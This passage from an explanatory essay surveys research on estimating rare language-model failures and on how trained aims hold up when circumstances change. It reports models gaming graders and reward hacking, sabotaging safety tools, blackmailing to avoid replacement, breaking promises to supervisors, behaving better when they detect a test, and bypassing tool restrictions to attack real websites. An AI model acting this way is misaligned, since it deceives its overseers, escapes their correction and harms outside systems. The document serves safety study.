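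$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is a failure}]\right].$$

Each failure that turns up counts for less in proportion to how much more likely the altered source made it.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply this to the answers a language model gives to a fixed request. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

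Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model and sampled from that. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered one gives it half the time. Five hundred samples from the original will most likely contain no harmful answers, while 500 from the altered model will contain about 250. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one, which averages 1/5,000. Adding up these weights and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. The team reports estimates of about this size from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

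The method requires access to the model's internals and an automated judge that recognizes harm. The altered model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. Mixing in some of the original model's behavior can ensure this, but an answer that stays rare in the mixture is still easy to miss.

An accurate estimate of how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to one request may not hold for another request that means the same thing. In one experiment, researchers had a language model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability went from about one in a million to 19 percent.

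In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would respond with a particular token (a word or piece of a word) to inputs drawn from a specified distribution, such as strings of random Spanish words. To have answers to check the estimates against, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, usually too few to see the chosen token even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates.

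Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare failure only if it finds some inputs that cause the failure, and this can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search would also miss a dangerous behavior if its trigger were this well hidden.

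One testing method doesn't need to find an input that makes the model fail. It records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different records as though the parts were independent. This turns 65,536 records into more than four billion artificial ones. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

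In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that searches over inputs often estimate the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero, whereas recombining records tends to overestimate it. An auditor worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer an overestimate. An estimate of zero from a failed search is particularly dangerous because it looks the same as evidence that the output is not a risk.

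Testers can also approach a rare failure in stages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, measured how often models write extremely long answers. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 1,000 artificial prompts, and the longest tenth of its answers ran past 492 tokens. They generated variations on the prompts behind those answers, and the longest tenth of the new answers ran past 1,022 tokens. One more round took the threshold to 2,243. In the last set, 23.3 percent of answers reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

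$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.233=0.000233,$$

or about 1 in 4,300. This took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one such answer.

The method works because answers can be any length, so the testers could always move to a slightly worse case. An AI that behaves perfectly until it has a real chance to seize control would show no milder failures for them to start from.

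### Extrapolating from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't happened yet. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behavior. A query can pass a test and still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. The researchers use these small probabilities to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

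They measure the elicitation probability of between 100 and 1,000 queries and keep the ten largest values. Write $Q(n)$ for the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$, it should roughly follow

$$-\log Q(n)= C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants $C$ and $k$. The researchers fit these constants to the ten values and then calculate $Q(n)$ for a much larger $n$.

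Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from -6 to -4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the queries become ten times rarer. One query in 10,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability above about 0.2 percent, and one in 100,000 would have one above about 1.7 percent. A model that looked safe in a test of 1,000 queries would be fairly likely to fail somewhere in a large deployment.

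Jones's team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72 percent of cases. It was too low in 34 percent, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the measurements. The team also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst of many sets of instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. Across their experiments, the forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the team had tested.

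These results are useful for failures that get gradually more likely as queries get worse. The forecast also assumes that the ten worst queries in a small sample follow the same pattern as far rarer ones. The narrow spike that Cross and colleagues put into an agent's values would break this assumption, because the values just outside the spike look normal. Similarly, a model with a very specific trigger might have elicitation probabilities close to zero for every query without the trigger, and the forecast would then be reassuring however dangerous the trigger was.

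### Replaying real conversations

Artificial queries may also differ greatly from what real users ask for. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests new models on conversations that people had with an earlier one. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehavior in these replies, and other AI graders count the known kinds. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic and compare the counts with their predictions. Real conversations also give a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

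The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct 54 percent of the time. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, partly because many rates had not changed much.

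The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live setups. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The conversations were therefore quite representative, but apparently minor technical mismatches still changed the rate of a rare behavior twentyfold.

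The researchers are also unusually clear about what their study could have missed. After GPT-5.4's release, an audit of about 700,000 real replies found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers conclude from this, with 95 percent confidence, that no new kind occurs more often than about once in 35,000 replies. This limit is nearly seven times looser than the $3/n$ bound for a sample of this size, because they assume that the audit reliably notices a new kind only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. At a billion replies a day, a kind of misbehavior just below their limit would occur more than 28,000 times daily.

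Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. It has about a 10 percent chance of appearing, and auditors would then have to recognize it from a single case.

### Each estimate belongs to a distribution

All of these methods estimate a failure rate under a particular distribution, whether of requests, random strings or past conversations. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

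A clean record does carry over to some other distributions. Let $\Lambda$ be the distribution that testers sampled and $\Lambda'$ the one the system meets in use. If no situation is more than $c$ times as likely under $\Lambda'$ as under $\Lambda$, the failure rate under $\Lambda'$ is at most $c$ times the rate under $\Lambda$. After $n$ clean tests, the 95 percent bound for the new distribution is therefore

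$$\frac{3c}{n}.$$

With 10,000 clean tests and $c=2$, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.06 percent, which hardly matters for everyday mistakes. The OpenAI study's results under a modest shift are reassuring. When the researchers replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 instead of 1.8.

But strong optimization can make $c$ enormous. At the railway junction, the agent raised the probability of a crash from one in a million to 91 percent, so $c$ was at least 910,000. After 10,000 clean tests, the formula would give a bound of at least 273. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the tests would give no information about how that agent behaves. If the testers never sample from some part of $\Lambda'$, no finite $c$ exists, and running more tests on $\Lambda$ doesn't help.

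Eshra and colleagues show how much the choice of distribution can matter even without an optimizing agent. They used a second language model to help generate their artificial prompts, and changing that model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B wrote answers of at least 20,000 tokens to 54.5 percent of the prompts from one generator and to 0.93 percent of those from another. The researchers say switching generators "changes the quantity being measured" and warn against reading any of their figures as a rate in real use.

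Wu and Hilton suggest that testers use a distribution "wide enough" to give some probability to every input that a model could meet in deployment. If even one of those inputs led to a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe under this distribution would be above zero. An estimate precise enough to distinguish that probability from zero would therefore test every input at once, which is close to what safety in every state requires.

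The probability of a dangerous input could be far smaller than any that Wu and Hilton's experiments covered. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about $10^{187}$ possible inputs of 40 tokens. If all are equally likely, a single bad one has a probability of $10^{-187}$, and the experiments went down only to $10^{-9}$. Dangerous inputs would probably come in large groups, such as all the texts that convince a model that nobody is watching, so their total probability could be far higher, but nobody knows how large those groups are. The estimate would also need a definition of catastrophe strict enough that a model couldn't meet it by accident on a meaningless string.

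### States that no sample contains

Testers may miss a state because it is rare, because they can't build it, or because it arises only once the system has real power. Better statistics help mainly with rarity. If a state has nonzero probability under the test distribution, more samples will eventually reach it, importance sampling may reach it sooner, and testers can search for it deliberately.

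Running more tests can't show how an agent would behave in a state that testers can't create. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, describes how the financial company Nubank tests its agents on simulated customers. When an agent uses a tool that would change a customer's records, the simulation returns a made-up response in the right format. Nubank can run 100 of these conversations in under ten minutes, but they don't show what the real systems would do, which changes would persist, or what side effects would follow.

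OpenAI's researchers faced the same difficulty with coding agents, which may take hundreds of actions that depend on files and services outside the conversation. Recreating these exactly can be infeasible, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems risks the harm the test is meant to prevent. The researchers instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services. They then showed a model a real episode and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated episode 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5 percent of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

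This progress is impressive and should make many ordinary situations testable. Simulated tests are weaker evidence about strange situations, because a simulator can include only what its builders anticipate or the model behind it generates. It could miss something like the evolved circuit that turned into a radio. The judge in OpenAI's comparison was also a language model and could easily miss the same things as the simulator.

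Some states arise only once a system has real power, so even a complete record of past conversations is little help in testing them. Suppose developers want to know whether an AI that runs a power grid would cut off a city to stop people from replacing it. Conversations with earlier models contain no such opportunity. Giving the AI a real one is dangerous, and a simulated one works only if the AI believes it is real. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their results provide no evidence about sudden jumps in a model's abilities, and that old conversations may not reveal failures that depend on new abilities.

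Developers can extend a system's powers gradually and treat each stage as a test for the next. An AI might first advise a power grid's operators, then control one substation, then a region. Conditions then change less at each stage, and engineers in other fields have long worked this way. Littlewood and Strigini list safety margins and small changes to trusted designs among the methods that justify more confidence than testing alone.

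Both practices are harder to apply to software. Littlewood and Strigini found no measure of how demanding a program's environment is, comparable to the load on a bridge, and no accepted way to say how similar two programs are. They ask whether, and how closely, building an automatic landing system resembles building a fly-by-wire system, which controls an aircraft electronically. Developers would need to answer a similar question when moving from an AI that controls one substation to an AI that controls a region, because the larger system could take actions that were unavailable to the smaller one.

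## How current language models behave when circumstances change

Language models already work in conditions they were not trained for, so researchers can observe what happens to a trained aim when circumstances change. Most experiments use *agents*, models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The results vary considerably between models.

### Drifting away from an instruction

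In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimizing the portfolio companies' carbon emissions. Each step covered one trading quarter, with new prices, news and emails. Some emails came from stakeholders who wanted higher profits instead, though none directly told the model to change its goal.

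The researchers sorted the stocks into those that served the assigned goal and those that served the competing one. They then compared the share of its budget that a model invested in the first group with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent under pressure, the drift score was 0.2. They averaged the scores over 20 runs.

All four models drifted from their goals to some degree. When they were assigned to pursue profit and pressured to lower emissions, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 under a plainly worded prompt, and the model with the highest score had abandoned its goal almost completely. But the best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

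In other runs, the model had to pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one, then switch back. The longer it had spent on the temporary goal, the more it drifted. It drifted partly through inaction, by not selling stocks that no longer served any purpose. Arike and colleagues found signs that models become more likely to continue earlier patterns as the record of their past actions grows.

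The highest scores probably overstate the problem. A human fund manager whose stakeholders kept asking for lower emissions might reasonably change strategy too, and a plain prompt doesn't specify whose wishes come first. The models also date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

### Safe in chat and unsafe at work

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers taught an experimental model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding environments used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat. It also began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools without being trained or instructed to, as IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reported.

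The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks, so testing it only in conversation would have missed the remaining problem. Making the safety training more varied was one remedy that worked.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, offers a possible explanation. A model may contain several policies and use cues in its input to choose between them. Training may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves.

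To demonstrate this, the researchers first trained a model on examples that gave it a mixture of policies. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that carried one of two formatting tags. The questions were identical under both tags, but training under either tag reduced performance under the other to zero. Reinforcement learning favored the policy that earned the most reward under the training tag, and that policy failed under the other.

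The same mechanism could cause trouble when deployment includes tasks absent from training, or when a model notices signs that time has passed. The researchers built the mixture on purpose and say it may not closely resemble natural failures. Still, the mechanism fits Anthropic's result well. If a model has one policy for chat and another for agentic work, safety training in chat may never affect the agentic policy.

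How far learned cheating spreads to new situations also depends on the model. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI built a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, after training on some of the exploits, became much more likely to use others they hadn't been trained on. Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did so only when the researchers explicitly asked them to cheat. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 conference paper, models trained in four games with built-in loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

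### Siding with the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated *grader* usually scores a model's work. A model might learn to pursue the grader's approval, much as the code checker that Friedl and colleagues describe might learn to report the engineer's opinion. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency *reward-seeking*. They change what a model believes about its grader and check whether the model's behavior changes accordingly.

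They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain style of Python code and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. Neither style is better, so a model that cares about users should follow the users' preference in both cases. Write $R$ for the share of answers with style $f$, $G$ for the grader and $D$ for the other party. The measure is

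$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

where the first term comes from the copy that learned that the grader prefers $f$ and the second from its opposite. A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

The second party is there because a model trying to please users might assume they like whatever the grader likes. In a similar case from early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must agree.

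The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. This rise was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. When neither party was the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

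Another experiment tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
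|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late checkpoint was honest depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The differences are more informative than the individual percentages. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because so much text about honesty had an effect of its own. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

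The summary on OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, includes a hand-picked example that needed no such documents. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

The evidence for an upward trend comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model may only mean that the method needs adjusting, since they had to refine their documents and training many times before they got reliable results. The warning is fair, but it also makes the claim harder to refute.

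The researchers' own checks offer some support for the method. Redwood Research, a safety organization, had separately trained two models to cheat on coding tests. On one style of code, the gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. This fits Redwood's earlier impression that GPT-OSS-120B had absorbed the cheating more deeply.

### Can variety favor the wrong goal?

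In CoinRun, developers could break the link between the coin and the end of the level by moving a few coins. Reward-seeking is harder to remove by adding new situations, because the grader still assigns the reward in all of them, and a model that predicts the grader correctly does well in each. A model that predicts wrongly and loses reward may learn to pursue the intended goal, or it may just learn to predict graders better.

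More varied training might make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

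Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose a model has 2,000 training episodes. It can succeed in an environment either by using a trick that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works everywhere. The odds of using the trick rather than behaving unsuccessfully start at 1 to 100, and the odds of working out what the grader rewards start at 1 to a million. A strategy's odds double with every 100 episodes in which it could succeed.

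If all 2,000 episodes take place in one environment, the odds of both strategies double 20 times, which multiplies them by about a million. The trick ends at odds of about 10,000 to 1, and thinking about the grader ends at about even odds. If the developers instead spread the episodes over 20 environments, each environment has its own trick, which gets only 100 episodes and reaches odds of 1 to 50. Thinking about the grader still benefits from all 2,000 episodes and again ends at about even odds, about 50 times the odds of each trick.

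*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a different toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very improbable. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor.

However, trying to do what the user wants also works across environments, so variety favors it just as it favors reward-seeking. It may well also start out more probable in a model that has learned from human writing. The outcome depends partly on the graders, because reward-seeking earns more wherever a grader rewards something the user wouldn't want. Each environment with a flawed grader is another chance for training to favor reward-seeking. Variety is good at removing narrow proxies like "go right", and Anthropic's results suggest that it helps safety training carry over from chat to other work.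 But developers can't rely on variety alone to produce the intended goal, because it also strengthens any proxy that is as general as the goal itself.

### Training that carried over

Another approach is to teach a model why a behavior is right, in the hope that the reasons will apply in situations the examples don't cover. Anthropic tested this on a scenario in which an agent could resort to blackmail, for instance to avoid being replaced. The researchers first trained a model on good responses to similar staged situations, which reduced the blackmail rate only from 22 to 15 percent. When they added reasoning about the model's values to those responses, keeping the prompts and final actions the same, the rate fell to 3 percent.

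Those training situations still resembled the test, unlike a second dataset in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reports that three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 84 million tokens of staged situations. Training on stories about a well-behaved AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants it to have, also reduced misbehavior to less than a third of its previous level, although this material had nothing to do with the test scenario.

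According to the post, as quoted by MarketNews, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on staged situations. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. The near-zero rate was therefore a misleading guide to its behavior outside situations like those in the test, though it was accurate within them.

A toy experiment on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog suggests that explaining values to a model can influence which values it learns from examples that fit several. Each model first trained on documents that explained one of two sets of values, then on the same demonstrations of preferences about cheese. Afterwards, each model's opinions on unrelated subjects, such as art and transport, followed the values in its own documents. This is a promising way for developers to influence how a model resolves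 ambiguities they can't remove from the training data.

The broadest favorable result comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared the resulting model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on these conversations did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The differences were statistically significant for 30 of the gains and three of the declines.

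The researchers also limited the special conversations to health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of deception and cheating on coding tasks. On a test with impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In a control experiment, they kept the varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the benefit came from what the training rewarded.

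Jagadeesh and colleagues then tried to undo the good behavior. A prompt that told the model to give bad medical advice lowered the ordinary model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the specially trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Further training on harmful medical advice also damaged the specially trained model's behavior in other areas less than it damaged that of a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Because of that difference, the resilience to further training might come from reinforcement learning in general.

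Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the small open model GPT-OSS-20B with their own data, but found much weaker effects on two other models. They suspect that their data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room for improvement.

Fixes for particular faults can also work in new circumstances. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

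These results are good evidence that training teaches models something beyond the cases it covers, but the models still fall well short of behaving well in every state. The score of 0.400 on the impossible coding tasks is almost three times the old one but still poor. A reward-seeking model would also improve on many of these tests if it had learned that graders favor honesty. Applying Højmark's method to OpenAI's specially trained model could help show whether this happened.

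### Recognizing a test

A good test score means less if a model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be from a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for random guessing.

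More recently, Højmark and colleagues reported that the early and late o3 checkpoints wrote explicitly about their grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts, in tests designed to bring this out. They also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.8, which describes a monitor of the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 distinguished internally between environments that were easier and harder to exploit, and that this distinction grew over training. These results come from different models and situations, so they don't form a trend, but they do show that monitoring only a model's written reasoning isn't enough.

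Models can behave very differently when they recognize a test. In Anthropic's original blackmail experiment, from 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was a test. This is only a correlation, since the runs may have differed in other ways. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides stronger, causal evidence that awareness of being tested makes covert misbehavior rarer. The researchers trained o3 to reason about rules against such misbehavior, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. Because test awareness may explain part of that drop, the full improvement may not extend to ordinary use.

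Testing can create a distributional shift. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the cases it classifies as likely tests and in 20 percent of the others. If it classifies 80 percent of test cases and 5 percent of real cases as likely tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 4.8 percent, while users will see a rate of about 19 percent.

A model can also score well because it treats a conflict between the grader's wishes and the user's as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 doing this when a prompt contrasted the two, and writing the code the user wanted. This is partly why they changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's wishes in a prompt.

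### Mistaking the real world for a simulation

The opposite mistake has already caused real damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes security evaluations in which Anthropic told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error left them connected to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems.

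In this case, the models' belief that nothing was real made an attack seem like part of the exercise. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being tested. The models may have been pursuing roughly the goal they were given, and went wrong because of a false belief about the state of the world. A requirement that covers facts the AI cannot see must also cover this case, even though changing the goal might not have prevented it.

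On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described another group of incidents, sorted into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own tool for fetching pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

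IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and left the name and contact fields empty. A made-up tip can waste an investigator's time on a real website, but the same text and click would have harmed nobody on a mock one.

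Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were significantly less severe than the security incidents. That seems fair. In several cases, the model seems to have simply treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task, and none of the cases shows a model with a hidden plan. A model may learn this habit when training rewards it for finishing tasks regardless of how it does so.

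Afterwards, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This protects outsiders but removes some of the most realistic test conditions, and simulated websites may give models more signs that they are being tested.

### From these models to far more capable ones

An experiment in which a current model fails can show that a certain kind of training can produce that failure, and it can give researchers something specific to measure. Anthropic makes this argument for its 2026 studies of agents that altered records or hid changes to code. With a concrete example, developers can look for similar behavior in later models and build safeguards against it.

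These findings don't transfer reliably even between models of the same period. Cheating spread in GPT-OSS but hardly at all in Qwen 3. The grader effect appeared in o3 but not in Olmo 3, and OpenAI's favorable result was strong in one small model and weak in two others. Because results differ this much among systems with broadly similar designs, a good or bad result from any one of them justifies little confidence in a forecast of how often a superintelligence would fail.

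Greater capability could also make models' behavior either more or less reliable when circumstances change. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on their tests of good traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained a relative weakness. Such scores could rise because models apply good principles better or because they predict their graders better. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as models learn more about their own situation, and they doubt that their method will keep working if models start to notice implanted beliefs.

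None of these experiments gave a model a real opportunity to take control from people, so none of them tested what Carlsmith calls dangerous inputs.

Researchers would learn more by measuring a trait in several generations of models, committing to a prediction of its level in the next one before training it, and checking the result. Apollo Research's framework is a step in this direction because it replaces verbal arguments about what training favors with measurable quantities. If its predictions held across large increases in capability, they would give developers some basis for extrapolating, at least until a model reached a situation where it no longer had reason to take its grader into account.

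## Training on the worst cases

Moving the coin in 2 percent of the CoinRun levels was enough to change what the agent learned, but the researchers already knew which link they wanted to break. Developers who don't know what proxy a system has learned can use an *adversary*, a second program or a team of people that searches for situations where the system does badly. The system trains on those situations, and the process repeats until the adversary finds no new ones.

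Paul Christiano argued for this approach in a 2018 essay on worst-case performance. He wanted a model that never gives an answer its overseer would judge catastrophic. He cared more about *malign* failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do harm, than about incompetence. He thought the basic problem was that some failures would probably escape any adversary. If finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, one adversary would find 24 failures in a year, and a thousand adversaries sharing the work would find only about ten more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so a deployed system will run into failures that the adversary missed.

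Developers could instead punish unacceptable behavior heavily and otherwise train as before. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) points out that this gives only an average-case guarantee, which holds only if the deployment distribution matches the training distribution. Developers therefore have to change the training situations too.

### Two theorems about rare situations

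Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare ordinary training, which aims for the best average result under a fixed distribution, with training that aims for the lowest worst-case regret. Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so they assume only that each method produces a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for its own objective.

Let results range from 0 to 1. Write $\alpha$ for the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and $\beta$ for the larger share in deployment. In each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best result by the intended goal. In every other level, a policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. According to Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, ordinary training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and has

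$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\le\varepsilon\quad\text{but}\quad G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})>\beta C.$$

The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. This policy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. Suppose 1 percent of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. Training can then stop at this policy. If 90 percent of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its deployment regret is above 0.72.

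The lemma by Friedl and colleagues covered goals that training can't distinguish at all. Theorem 1 also covers goals that training does distinguish, but too rarely to affect the score noticeably. Like the lemma, it shows only that the failure is possible, because it leaves out the biases that make training favor one goal over another.

Theorem 2 is about a policy whose largest regret over all distributions is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any policy can achieve. The deployment distribution is one of those distributions, so

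$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\le\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon=\varepsilon.$$

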